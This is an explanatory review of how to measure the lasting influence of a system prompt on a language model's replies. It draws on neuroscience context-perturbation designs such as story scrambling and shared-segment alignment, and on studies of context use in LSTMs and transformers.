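# Measuring How Long Early Instructions Keep Steering a Language Model

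## Background: early instructions and the neuroimaging designs for tracing past input

A large language model is a program that continues text. A company that deploys one as a chatbot, or as an agent for long tasks, usually puts its standing instructions in text before the conversation. An airline might open every conversation with a rule that the assistant must never promise a refund. The rule stays at the top as the conversation grows, sometimes over hundreds of turns. How long it keeps affecting the replies is a causal question, which an experiment can answer by changing the rule, leaving everything after it the same, and checking whether the next reply changes.

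Compliance alone doesn't show whether an early instruction still affects the model. Suppose that at turn 300 a customer demands money back and the assistant declines to promise any. The rule may have caused that reply. But the model might have declined without the rule, because its training made it cautious about money or because it had already declined eleven times in the conversation and was continuing the pattern. A broken rule is nearly as hard to interpret. If the assistant does promise the refund, the rule may still have raised the chance of a refusal from 5% to 40%, leaving a 60% chance that the assistant would promise it anyway.

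Neuroscientists faced the same difficulty when studying people listening to stories. A brain region's response to a sentence depends on that sentence and may also depend on what the listener heard half a minute earlier. In an ordinary story, the sentence always follows the same material, so the two effects are hard to separate. In the 2000s, researchers began to separate them by shuffling stories and films, placing the same sentence after different ones, and comparing the responses. Changing the earlier material while keeping the current input identical is called a context perturbation. These designs need little change to work on language models, but one of their assumptions does not carry over.

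### Tokens, context and the next-token distribution

Language models process text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Jain, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation*, describe a language model as a neural network that learns to predict the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities together are called the next-token distribution. Ling, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *Exploring Temporal Sensitivity in the Brain Using Multi-timescale Language Models*, trained a small model on the books of Lewis Carroll with a vocabulary of 7,006 tokens, so its output at each step is 7,006 probabilities that add up to one. Commercial models have much larger vocabularies, but their output has the same form.

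To produce a reply, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the reply is complete. The text the model runs on at any moment is its context, and the context window is the largest number of tokens the context can hold. In a chatbot, the context begins with the system prompt, where the deployer sets the rules, task or character. The turns follow, each of which is one message from the user or one reply from the model. A system prompt is the most common kind of early instruction, a term that also covers a goal, persona or safety rule that a user sets near the beginning.

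The model's own replies go back into the context, so an early instruction can affect a late reply through the replies in between. Each reply is also only one draw from a long series of distributions. Two runs with the same context may therefore give different replies by chance, and two runs with different system prompts may give the same reply even though the underlying probabilities differ considerably. Comparing the distributions instead of the replies avoids both of these sampling effects.

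### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Let P be the next-token distribution with the original instruction in place and Q the distribution after a perturbation, at the same point in the same conversation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from Q to P is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all tokens x. With logarithms to base 2 the result is in bits. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A token contributes heavily when P makes it likely and Q makes it unlikely.

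Take a case with only two possible tokens. A system prompt tells the assistant to answer in French, the user has been mixing French and English, and the reply can begin with "Oui" or "Yes". With the instruction the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. With a neutral system prompt they are 0.5 and 0.5. Then

D(P‖Q) = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits.

In the other direction, D(Q‖P) is 0.737 bits. The KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. D(P‖Q) also becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to a token that P allows, and very large if Q gives it almost zero, so a few rare tokens can dominate the result.

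The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), with M = ½ (P + Q).

In the example, M is 0.7 and 0.3. The two KL terms are 0.168 and 0.126 bits, so the JS divergence, which is half their sum, is 0.147 bits. It is the same in both directions and lies between 0 and 1 bit, reaching 1 only when the two distributions have no token in common.

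However, the JS divergence does not shrink in proportion to the difference in probability. Suppose that, much later in the conversation, the instruction gives "Oui" a probability of only 0.6, against 0.5 without it. The difference in probability has fallen from 40 percentage points to 10, a factor of four, while the JS divergence has fallen from 0.147 to about 0.007 bits, a factor of twenty. The same effect will therefore seem to drop faster with distance when plotted as JS divergence than in percentage points, so anyone who reports one of these curves has to say which measure it uses.

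### Scrambling a film or a story

The oldest of the three designs comes from *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex* (2008), in which Hasson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched silent films played forward, played backward, or cut into pieces and shuffled. Early visual areas gave equally reproducible responses whatever the order. Several higher areas gave reproducible responses only when the film ran forward. Some of these areas depended on roughly 12 seconds of earlier film and others on roughly 36.

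This stretch of past input is called the temporal receptive window. It is the temporal version of an older spatial concept, the receptive field, which is the patch of the visual scene where light can affect a given neuron. Lee and Chen (2024), in *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts across the cortical hierarchy*, explain that if a region has a window of a few seconds, changing material from before those seconds should not affect its present response.

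Lerner, Honey and colleagues, in *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows Using a Narrated Story* (2011), applied the method to speech. They used "Pie-man", a seven-minute true story that Jim O'Grady told live in New York. They marked by hand where every word, sentence and paragraph ended, then made three versions by shuffling the 608 words (about 0.7 seconds each), the 69 sentences (about 7.7 seconds each) or the 11 paragraphs (about 38 seconds each). All three contained the same sounds as the original in a different order. A fourth version played the whole recording backward, which made even the words unintelligible. They scanned listeners with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity indirectly through the oxygen level of the blood, and collected usable data from 11 people for each version.

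For each small cube of brain tissue, they then correlated one person's signal over the course of a recording with the average signal of everyone else who had heard the same recording. They repeated this for each person and averaged the results. Random fluctuations differ from brain to brain, so a high correlation means that the recording drove the signal. A region that responds only to the sound at each moment will show high correlations even for shuffled words, because all the listeners heard the same shuffled words. A region that has to combine meaning over half a minute will show low correlations for shuffled words, because without connected meaning to combine, its activity will vary differently in each listener.

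The results formed a gradient. Early auditory cortex responded reliably to every version, including the backward one. Farther along the upper part of the temporal lobe, Lerner and colleagues found areas that responded reliably only when at least the words were intact, followed by areas that required intact sentences. The junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, the precuneus (a region on the inner surface of the parietal lobe) and parts of the frontal lobe responded reliably only to whole paragraphs or the whole story. The medial prefrontal cortex responded reliably only to the intact story.

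Lerner and colleagues also compared the response to a sentence in its proper place with the response to the same sentence elsewhere. Without this comparison, correlating listeners within one version is not quite a context perturbation. The researchers cut the recorded brain signal at the sentence boundaries, rearranged the pieces into the story's original order, and correlated this rebuilt signal with the signal from the intact story. Blood-oxygen signals are slow and blur together, so the researchers had to exclude all sentences shorter than six seconds, 46% of the total. In early auditory cortex, the rebuilt signal matched the intact one for every version. In a region further back along the temporal lobe, it matched for shuffled sentences, which means that a sentence evoked much the same response whatever came before it. At the temporoparietal junction, only the rebuilt paragraphs matched.

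They also checked how strongly each region responded, using the spread of the signal over time as a stand-in for its size. Scrambling made no detectable difference to this measure, even in regions where it had greatly reduced the agreement between listeners. The higher regions were just as active during a list of random words, so an experimenter who recorded only the amount of activity would have concluded that order did not matter. An experimenter could make a similar mistake with a language model by recording only the length of its replies or a single compliance score.

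Researchers who use scrambling acknowledge its weaknesses. It sorts brain regions into a few timescale categories instead of producing a curve, because the experimenter tests only a few segment lengths. Lee and Chen used recordings of people watching *Dog Day Afternoon* intact, in pieces of about 7 to 22 seconds, and in pieces of about a second. They gave a small volume of brain a "medium" window if the correlation between viewers exceeded 0.2 for the intact film and the long pieces but not for the short ones, so two neighbouring volumes at 0.19 and 0.21 would get different labels. People also don't listen to 608 words in random order the way they listen to a story. Jain and colleagues object that scrambled speech is unnatural and that the design assumes all regions with short timescales behave alike.

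That last worry can explain the entire hierarchy without any memory for context, as Chien and Honey (2020) showed in *Constructing and Forgetting Temporal Context in the Human Cerebral Cortex*. If people engage less with scrambled material, and engagement makes brain responses more reliable in higher regions than in sensory ones, then scrambling would lower the correlations in higher regions even if no region retained anything from earlier in the story. Chien and Honey simulated this account, and it reproduced the scrambling results as well as a model with real integration over time, so they needed a different experiment to choose between the two.

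### Putting the same segment after different ones

Their solution was to follow a shared segment second by second. One group of people heard a story in its proper order and another heard it with the segments shuffled. Dominey (2021), in *Narrative event segmentation in the cortical reservoir*, writes the intact story as A, B, C, D and the shuffled one as A, C, B, D. Both groups hear D, but one has just heard C and the other has just heard B. Fifteen seconds into D, the last fifteen seconds of input are the same for both groups. The two groups' responses in a brain region should match almost at once if the region responds only to the present sound, but should converge gradually if its response depends on the last ten seconds.

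At each moment, Chien and Honey correlated the spatial pattern of activity in a region between people, both within the intact and shuffled groups and across them. The correlation within each group stayed roughly flat throughout a segment, while the correlation across groups began near zero and climbed. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the climb and defined the region's alignment time as the moment when the curve reached half its maximum. This was around 4 seconds in early auditory regions and longer at successive stages of processing, reaching 10 seconds or more in some of the highest regions. The engagement account predicts the same alignment time everywhere, so it can't be the whole explanation, though Chien and Honey kept it as a possible contributor to the overall height of the curves.

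Part of the climb occurs because the blood signal that fMRI measures is slow. The signal from the previous segment carries over into the new one, so the groups would differ at first even in a region with no memory. fMRI therefore cannot establish the shortest windows. This carryover cannot explain the gradient, however, because the blood response's peak time varies by only one or two seconds across regions, whereas alignment times varied by about eight seconds.

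The same recordings contain the opposite transition. Both groups hear A, and then one hears B while the other hears C. Now the groups share a past and differ in their present, and the experimenter can time how quickly the agreement between them dissolves. Chien and Honey call the approach to agreement "construction" of context and the loss of agreement "forgetting". In the simplest model of memory a single constant governs both. Such a model updates its stored context at each step by the rule

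context(t + 1) = ρ × context(t) + β × input(t),

and a region with a large ρ both takes in new material slowly and lets go of old material slowly. In simulations of this model the two times correlated across regions at 0.99. In the 70 brain regions that gave usable curves the correlation was −0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Regions that took ten seconds to come into line with new input could drop the old context as fast as auditory cortex did.

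Chien and Honey attributed the mismatch to a gate. In their account, when new input is surprising, as at the abrupt joins in a shuffled story, the region discards its stored context instead of blending it with what comes next. A model with such a gate fitted their data, but the cause of the mismatch is less certain than the mismatch itself, because Dominey produced a similar pattern without a gate. He fed word vectors from the story into a network with fixed random connections, and its units showed a wide range of construction times alongside a nearly constant forgetting time.

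When people say a model "forgets" its system prompt, they usually mean something that corresponds to Chien and Honey's construction curve, not their forgetting curve. To test it, an experimenter runs two copies of a conversation with different system prompts and identical later turns, and measures how much shared text it takes before the outputs agree. The copies have different pasts but the same present input, as in the transition from B or C to D. The forgetting curve would apply to two conversations with the same system prompt and different later turns, and would measure how long the shared beginning keeps their outputs alike. The two times differed in the brain, so an experimenter can't measure one in a language model and report it as the other.

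### Temporal context invariance and the noise ceiling

Sam Norman-Haignere and colleagues developed the third design, temporal context invariance, for systems whose response to sound is too complicated to describe with a simple formula. It is used to find a segment length at which the response to a segment no longer depends on the sounds around it. Researchers tested the method on artificial neural networks and on recordings from human auditory cortex. *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information within a constrained and context-invariant temporal window* (Sabat, Gouyette and colleagues, 2025) later applied it to individual neurons in ferrets.

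The ferrets heard speech, music and ferret calls, cut into segments and joined in two different orders, so every segment occurred twice with different neighbours. For a given segment length, say 64 milliseconds, Sabat and colleagues made a table of a neuron's responses for each order, with one row per segment and one column per moment. They then correlated matching columns. The resulting cross-context correlation at 20 milliseconds after segment onset, for example, shows whether the segments that drove the neuron hard at that moment in one order also did so in the other.

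When the shared segment begins, the neuron's responses in the two orders should differ, because the neuron is still responding to the previous segment, which differs between the orders. The correlation between the responses rises as the shared segment continues. If the neuron's window is shorter than the segment, at some point the whole window lies inside the segment and the neighbouring segments don't affect the response. The correlation would then be exactly 1 for a perfectly reliable neuron. If the window is longer than the segment, it always includes some of the surrounding segments, so the correlation stays below 1.

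Real neurons are not perfectly reliable, so Sabat and colleagues also measured a noise ceiling, which may be the most useful part of the design. They played the same sequence twice, in the same order, and computed the same correlation between the two repeats. Because the context is identical, only noise can keep this correlation below 1. Suppose the correlation across contexts levels off at 0.6. If the repeats also correlate at 0.6, the context has no measurable effect, but if they correlate at 0.9, it has a considerable one. The correlation across contexts therefore can't be interpreted without the ceiling, which Sabat and colleagues computed separately for each neuron, segment length and moment because reliability varies with all three.

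Nearly every neuron that responded reliably to sound reached its ceiling at some segment length and then followed the ceiling until the segment ended. Some neurons needed only 15 milliseconds, while others needed 32, 64 or 128. The researchers modelled each neuron's window as a smooth hump and defined its width as the shortest interval containing 75% of its mass. Across 345 neurons, the widths ranged from about 15 to about 150 milliseconds, with a median of 31 in primary auditory cortex and 54 in the areas beyond it. These windows are a hundred times shorter than those in the story experiments, but they also lengthen from early to later stages.

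The ferret experiment is also relevant to the choice of unit for measuring distance. Lerner and colleagues had expected the length of a window to depend on the amount of information rather than on elapsed time, because a sentence remains intelligible when spoken at a third of the normal speed. Sabat and colleagues tested this idea in ferret neurons by stretching and compressing sounds by a factor of two, and the windows stayed almost exactly the same length in milliseconds. None of these studies ran the test in regions that follow a plot over half a minute, so the result does not refute Lerner and colleagues about those regions. For a language model, the choice is between tokens and turns. An experimenter can test it in the same way, by making each turn longer while keeping the number of turns fixed and checking which unit the effect follows.

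### The dispute over language regions

Studies using films, stories and ferret calls have all found that sensory areas have short windows and later areas have longer ones, but their results differ on how fine the gradient is. In *No evidence for differences among language regions in their temporal receptive windows*, Blank and Fedorenko (2020) repeated Lerner and colleagues' experiment with the same story in the same five versions, but located the regions differently. Lerner and colleagues had matched brains by position. Language areas sit in slightly different places in different people, close to areas that do other things, so the same coordinate can fall inside the language network in one listener and outside it in another. Blank and Fedorenko first had each participant read sentences and lists of made-up words. Then, in each of seven parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, they picked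 out the tissue that responded more to the sentences.

Blank and Fedorenko's second complaint was that earlier work had not tested whether the effect of scrambling varies from region to region. Showing that regions have different windows requires this test, because one region can track a word list significantly and another not, even when the difference between the two is insignificant. They ran the test with 19 participants. The effect varied across all seven regions (p = 0.014), but the variation came from one of them, the middle frontal gyrus. The other six showed no significant difference (p = 0.16). As a group, the language regions tracked shuffled sentences as well as the intact story, shuffled words less well, and the backward recording worst.

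Blank and Fedorenko's finding of no difference could have reflected a lack of statistical power. To check, they repeated the analysis on nearby tissue that responded less specifically to language, and there they did find differences between regions. When they matched brains by position, as the earlier study had, they recovered a similar map. Some doubt remains because a narrower test on only shuffled sentences and shuffled words came close to significance in the six regions (p = 0.057). They did not dispute the wider hierarchy. In their data, auditory cortex had a shorter window than the language network, and a network associated with memory for events had a longer one.

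Later recordings from inside the skull explain much of the disagreement. *Neural populations in the language network differ in the size of their…* (Regev, Casto and colleagues, 2024, again including Fedorenko) reports recordings from 22 epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted before surgery. The patients read eight-word sentences, jumbled words, and nonsense versions of both. The electrodes that responded to language fell into three groups, with windows of about one, four and six words, and the groups were intermingled throughout the network. One fMRI measurement point covers a million neurons or more and takes about two seconds, so if every region contains a similar mixture of short and long windows, the regions will look alike in fMRI even though the neural populations within them differ. *A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations* (Cavanagh, Hunt and Kennerley,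 2020) reviews comparable variety among single neurons in monkeys, but the studies it covers inferred timescales from how long a neuron's resting activity stays similar to its earlier activity, without changing any input.

As in this episode, averages can mislead when measuring the influence of instructions. A system prompt may contain a rule about tone that affects almost every token and a rule about refunds that affects only a few. An average over all the tokens in all the replies could show a smooth, moderate decline in influence even if one rule had kept its effect and the other had lost it entirely.

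### What carries over to a language model

Experiments are far easier to repeat on a language model than on a person, who already knows the ending when hearing a story a second time. Chien and Honey found higher agreement within the intact group than within the shuffled group at the temporoparietal junction, but could not say whether engagement or familiarity caused it. A language model keeps nothing from one run to the next unless its deployer adds a memory feature. The experimenter can save a conversation at turn 300, make a thousand copies, and run each with a different change to the system prompt. The same context gives the same next-token distribution, apart from small numerical differences in the hardware, but replies drawn from it still vary by chance. Experimenters therefore still need repeats like those that gave Sabat and colleagues their noise ceiling. Here the repeats give a noise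 floor instead, because noise raises a divergence whereas it lowers a correlation, and the effect of an instruction has to exceed that floor.

Control over the input is just as complete. The experimenter can swap the instruction for another of the same length, scramble its parts or remove it, while keeping every later token identical. The output is available directly, so blood flow doesn't blur it and nothing has to be excluded for being shorter than six seconds. Testing a new condition requires some computing time but no new participants. Jain and colleagues recommend simulated experiments on models of the brain for this reason, but they add that experiments on real brains must follow because the simulation may be wrong. That follow-up isn't needed when the model is itself the object of study.

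Unlike the listeners in the scanner, who contributed nothing to the story "Pie-man", a chatbot writes about half of its own context. An experimenter who changes the system prompt but holds the later text constant must therefore keep replies that the model wrote under the old prompt and might not have written under the new one.

The assumption about memory does not carry over. The linear model that Chien and Honey tested keeps past input only in a stored state, and each new input overwrites part of it. Older, recurrent language models worked in a similar way. Ling and colleagues used one of these, and could set each unit's forgetting time with a single parameter. Nearly all current chatbots instead use the transformer architecture, which computes each new token with access to every earlier token in the context. At turn 300, the system prompt is still there word for word, and the model can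 in effect reread it.

So an instruction's influence can be nil for a long stretch and then return in full when a user raises the subject it covers. It need not fade smoothly with distance, or disappear for good beyond some window, as the influence of past sound did in the ferret neurons. Every neuron in the auditory experiments had something to respond to in every segment, but an instruction affects only the replies it is relevant to, so an experimenter has to measure its influence on those replies. Two hundred turns about luggage can't show whether the airline's refund rule still influences the model, because swapping the rule would leave those replies unchanged either way.

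## What swapping, scrambling and removal show on ordinary text

A transformer can attend to everything in its context, but a trained one may still make little use of the distant parts. Researchers have tested this since 2018 by perturbing the context, mostly in newspaper articles, encyclopaedia entries and novels. On such text, the last sentence or two has the most influence, and the influence of older text declines gradually with no clear cutoff. The influence of an instruction may follow a different pattern, because ordinary sentences rarely have to control what comes thousands of words later.

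### Recurrent models

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM (long short-term memory network), one of the older recurrent models. They measured the damage from each perturbation in perplexity, which reflects a model's average uncertainty about the next word. A perplexity of 60, roughly this model's score on newspaper text, means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

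They first removed everything except the last 150 tokens of newspaper text, or the last 250 tokens of Wikipedia text, and perplexity rose by only about 1%. The figure of about 200 tokens of useful context comes from this result, but it is an average across words. To predict determiners such as "the", the model used only the last 10 tokens. It used about 50 for common words and more than 200 for rarer ones.

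Scrambling gave a shorter range. Shuffling the words inside a 20-token stretch greatly raised the model's error only when the stretch was the most recent one, and shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back did not raise it. Replacing that distant text with random text did raise it, so the model was still using which words had occurred, but not their order. An instruction retained without its word order would be of little use, because "ask the manager before you refund the customer" and "refund the customer before you ask the manager" contain the same words.

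Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, adapted the shared-segment experiment that Chien and Honey had run on people listening to a story. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* that join two parts with a comma and "and". They ran an LSTM on the second part after its true first part, and again after 30 random segments from elsewhere in the novel. For each of the 650 numbers, or units, that make up the upper layer's stored state, they tracked how much the activation differed between the true and random contexts. They defined a unit's timescale as the number of shared words before this difference halved.

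Of the 635 units that gave usable curves, about 70% had timescales under 3 words and about 13% over 7. Some units still differed clearly after more than 20 shared words. These figures are compatible with the 200 tokens that Khandelwal and colleagues found. A timescale of 3 words is the point where a typical unit has lost half the effect, whereas 200 tokens is the point where only a 1% effect is left on predictions, which draw on all the units at once, including the few slow ones.

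Chien and colleagues also replaced the comma at the end of the context with a full stop. The number of words stayed the same, but most units now showed little dependence on what came before.

### Lost information and unfamiliar input

Scrambling a context removes information, but it also produces a kind of text that was not in the model's training data. The model's predictions can get worse for either reason. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledged this and described their measured losses as upper bounds.

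To tell the two causes apart, O'Connor and Andreas trained a new transformer for each perturbation, so that each model learned to use the altered text as well as it could (*What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, 2021). They then calculated what share of the benefit of 512 extra tokens each perturbation destroyed. For example, if the average prediction error is 3.10 without the extra tokens, 3.00 with them, and 3.04 for a model trained with them shuffled, then shuffling destroyed 40% of the benefit.

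In their experiments, shuffling all the words destroyed 41% of the benefit for the 256 tokens directly after the altered text and 84% for the next 256. Shuffling intact sentences destroyed only 17% and 14%, respectively. So distant word order carried usable information for this transformer, unlike for the LSTM, but sentence order carried little. The total benefit was small, though, as lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%.

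*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) reports that, for a model built to handle long inputs, shuffling the distant text gave slightly better predictions than leaving it intact. Altering up to 6,000 distant tokens hardly affected the prediction of common words, but it made rare words harder to predict. Deleting the distant occurrences of a word also made that word harder to predict, unless it appeared again in the last 2,000 tokens. An instruction is more like these rare words than like average text, because it affects few predictions but may change those a lot.

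A scrambled system prompt might change a model's replies simply because gibberish is unfamiliar input. This is less of a problem with swaps, because both versions of the context can be ordinary text.

### Word swaps and the shape of the window

In *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023) used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. They fed it 600-word passages without punctuation or capital letters, swapped one word for another that was plausible in the same place, and recorded how much each unit's activation changed at that word and at every later position.

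They averaged these changes over many passages and swaps and divided by the change at the swapped word itself. The result is an integration window, a curve that starts at 1 and shows how much of a word's effect is left Δ words later. Of the curves they tried, a mixture of two fitted best:

θ(Δ) = c(Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c)e^(−bΔ).

The first term is a power law, which loses the same fraction of its value each time Δ + 1 doubles, and so falls more and more slowly. The second is an exponential, which loses the same fraction with every further word. c, between 0 and 1, sets the power law's share, while a and b set how fast each term falls.

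Take c = 0.27 and a = 0.51, which are close to the median values in layers 11 and 12. At a distance of 99 words the power-law term is

0.27 × 100^(−0.51) = 0.27 × 0.0955 = 0.026.

With b = 0.7, the median in layer 6, the exponential term has shrunk to about 10^(−30) by 99 words, so the remaining 2.6% of the peak effect comes entirely from the power law. At 599 words, near the end of the passage, 1.0% is left. An exponential that also fell to 2.6% at 99 words would be down to less than a billionth of the peak by 599.

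The same curve falls to 0.55 after one word and 0.33 after two, so its half-influence distance (the distance at which half the effect is left) is between one and two words. That number alone understates how long a word keeps mattering, because the small effects in the tail add up. In GPT-2's final layer, the power-law part of the window had about twenty times the total weight of the exponential part.

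Early layers had shorter windows. The median of c rose from 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11, and the median of a fell by half between layers 3 and 12, so the later layers had a larger tail that decayed more slowly. Skrill and Norman-Haignere found the same mixture in LLaMA, a larger model from Meta, and in RoBERTa, which processes text in both directions and has a window on each side.

In an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the windows were flat apart from a peak at the swapped word, meaning that a change had the same effect at every other distance. The decay in the trained model therefore comes from training, not from the transformer architecture alone. Further training could change the decay again, so a window measured on a model trained only to continue text may not hold after the developer trains that model to follow instructions.

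These percentages measure changes in activations, which can change without altering any prediction. The procedure also uses the absolute size of every change, so a 2.6% effect on the units could correspond to a much larger or smaller effect on the next-token distribution.

Sarkar and Howard (2026), in *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, trained a network on a toy language whose "letters" form "words" and whose "words" form "sentences". They cut the input into blocks of between 1 and 729 symbols, shuffled the blocks, and put the network's responses back into the original order, as Lerner and colleagues had done with brain signals. They took each layer's window to be its half-maximum scrambling scale, the block length at which the correlation with the response to the intact input fell to half its maximum. This scale grew roughly exponentially from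 layer to layer, even though every layer had the same range of built-in time constants.

The measure would also work on a language model, though this network is not one. A scrambling scale is not interchangeable with a half-influence distance, because the average token in a 40-token block has only about 20 intact tokens before it. A scrambling scale of 40 therefore implies that the layer needs far fewer than 40 tokens of intact past.

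### Sentence boundaries

Sentence boundaries, as well as distance, limited a word's influence in GPT-2. In a second experiment, Skrill and Norman-Haignere joined five unrelated 12-word sentences, again without punctuation, and compared swaps at equal distances with and without a sentence boundary in between. The boundary made almost no difference in the first layer, but in later layers a swap had less effect across a boundary. Their measure of this reduction rose from a median of 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12. The reduction was somewhat smaller in natural paragraphs, where neighbouring sentences are related. Paragraph boundaries had no more effect than sentence boundaries, but the test paragraphs, which ChatGPT had written, did not always change topic.

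Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, looked for the same effect in the output, since some internal units may contribute nothing to behaviour. They gave GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, 100 words from articles in English and Chinese. They kept the last 1 to 20 words intact as a local window and removed the earlier text, shuffled its words or replaced each word with a random one. The local-prediction deficit is the JS divergence between the model's prediction from the altered text and its prediction from the full text.

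They also varied how far back the current sentence began, from 1 to 20 words, for a total of 1.6 million tests per model and language. The deficit shrank as the window grew, and a power law usually described the decline best. The deficit dropped sharply once the window reached past the start of the current sentence, then levelled off. GPT-2 with random weights showed no such drop.

The drop nearly disappeared when Liu and Ding deleted the last punctuation mark before the word to be predicted. When they kept the punctuation but replaced nouns and verbs with random ones, the drop shrank but did not disappear. They concluded that the models find sentence boundaries mainly by punctuation.

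The design of the test may explain part of this. If random words run straight into half a sentence, nothing marks where the nonsense ends unless there is a full stop inside the window. Indeed, the drop was larger with shuffled or random words outside the window than with nothing there. Punctuation can't be the only cue, because Skrill and Norman-Haignere found their boundary effect in text without punctuation. But they had joined unrelated sentences, so the subject changed abruptly at each boundary. They also measured internal units, whose changes may not affect the output.

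Liu and Ding gave a version of the test to 100 people, who read Chinese articles and wrote the next one to six characters. The current sentence always began 10 words back, and the intact window was 8 to 12 words long, with random words before it. People showed a weaker boundary effect than the models. Their deficit fell at a window of 9 words, before the window reached the boundary, perhaps because they could guess where the sentence began. The human figures are rough because each article had only about ten answers per window length in the random-word condition, and two sets of ten answers would differ considerably even for the same text.

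The effect in models was about the same with 1,000 words of text as with 100. It was also about the same in Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters.

None of these tests included the special tokens that usually separate a chatbot's system prompt from the first user message, and each turn from the next. Chatbots do follow system prompts across those boundaries, so either training on conversations teaches them to do it, or the loss at a boundary is small when the earlier text is relevant.

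### Longer texts and newer models

More recent work extends the measurements to thousands of tokens. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, used Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model without chat training, on 449 documents from ten collections of writing and speech. He took 30 tokens from the middle of each document and measured how much easier they became to predict as he revealed up to 1,024 earlier tokens. He did this with the earlier tokens in order and then shuffled, and subtracted the shuffled benefit from the ordered one.

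Each token's remaining contribution fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is its distance back. A token 500 back therefore contributed about a tenth as much as one 50 back. But the range from 100 to 1,000 back contains ten times as many tokens as the range from 10 to 100, so the two ranges contributed about equally in total.

Perplexity fell with longer context even on sequences of random tokens, where earlier tokens carry no information about later ones, and the decline looked like a power law. Subtracting the shuffled baseline removed almost all of this decline. Without such a control, a plot of benefit against context length can show slow decay where no dependence exists.

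Barenholtz also deleted earlier sentences one at a time. Within the last 32 tokens, about 90% of deletions made the prediction worse. Beyond 500 tokens, the share was 55 to 60%, not far above the 50% expected if deletions made predictions better or worse at random. He also found that a document's opening sentences had almost no more influence than their distance would predict. In talks they had no extra effect, and in fiction the first one or two had a very small one, perhaps because they introduce characters who return later.

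Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how much recent text a model needs to predict the next token. They first showed the model only the last 32 tokens, then lengthened this window until the model confidently predicted the correct token. In documents of up to 7,000 tokens, 75 to 80% of predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. Mistral-7B-Instruct, the chat-trained model among the three they tested, showed the same pattern on these documents.

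Two features of this test favour short contexts. Vakilian and colleagues kept only tokens that the model could predict correctly and confidently, which leaves out much of the text where distant information might have helped. They also counted a context as sufficient once the right token was clearly the most probable, even if the other probabilities were wrong. When they required the whole next-token distribution to match closely, a larger share of predictions needed long contexts, and some, mostly in shorter texts, needed nearly all of the preceding text.

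Average prediction also keeps improving at much longer distances. Scheibner and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found gains as context grew to at least 10,000 characters, or somewhat under 2,000 English words. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports gains in contexts as long as 32,000 tokens, spread over many tokens. These results are consistent with short-context dominance if distant text changes a minority of predictions substantially and gives most of them only small gains that add up.

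### From ordinary text to instructions

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, October 2026) comes closer to the situation of a system prompt, because the text it changes always comes first. Xiang gave small Pythia and Qwen2.5 models pairs of different prompts, following both prompts in a pair with the same Wikipedia passage, and compared the internal states along that passage. The prompts in some pairs differed by one word, while others were paraphrases or translations of each other, and others had nothing in common.

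After t tokens of shared text, the difference between the states fell roughly as t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models beyond the first layers. At these exponents, each tenfold increase in distance leaves 20% to 28% of the difference. Xiang measured this over at most 2,048 tokens, in models of 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

In untrained models the difference faded more slowly, with α between about 0.2 and 0.5, whereas Skrill and Norman-Haignere found no fading. The position of the changed text may explain the discrepancy. A model with random weights spreads its attention almost evenly over the context, so a word's influence depends on how many other tokens there are. Skrill and Norman-Haignere swapped words within a passage, where the distance could be short even when the context was long. In Xiang's experiment the prompt came first, so distance and context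 length increased together. Because a system prompt also comes first, a test on one has to separate the effect of distance from that of context length.

Xiang also proved that, under certain conditions on the architecture, the influence of a fixed-length prompt must eventually vanish for any fixed later text. The theorem limits this influence only at enormous distances, so an instruction could still have no effect for a long stretch and then take full effect when its subject comes up. Based on measured attention scores in a trained Pythia model, the bound on a 100-token prompt becomes informative only well beyond a billion tokens in the early layers, and at even longer distances in the deeper layers.

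Researchers have also begun to use removal and replacement on chat models, but so far only on the model's replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that in real conversations, models often answered about as well with a reduced history, such as one without their earlier replies, as with the full one. An automated judge scored the answers and agreed with human raters at least 90% of the time. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and Fu (2026) replayed 2,973 conversations with the earlier replies replaced by neutral text. Performance rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the effect varied between tasks. Neither study measured an integration window for a chat model, because neither tracked one early passage at increasing distances, and both left the user's instructions in place.

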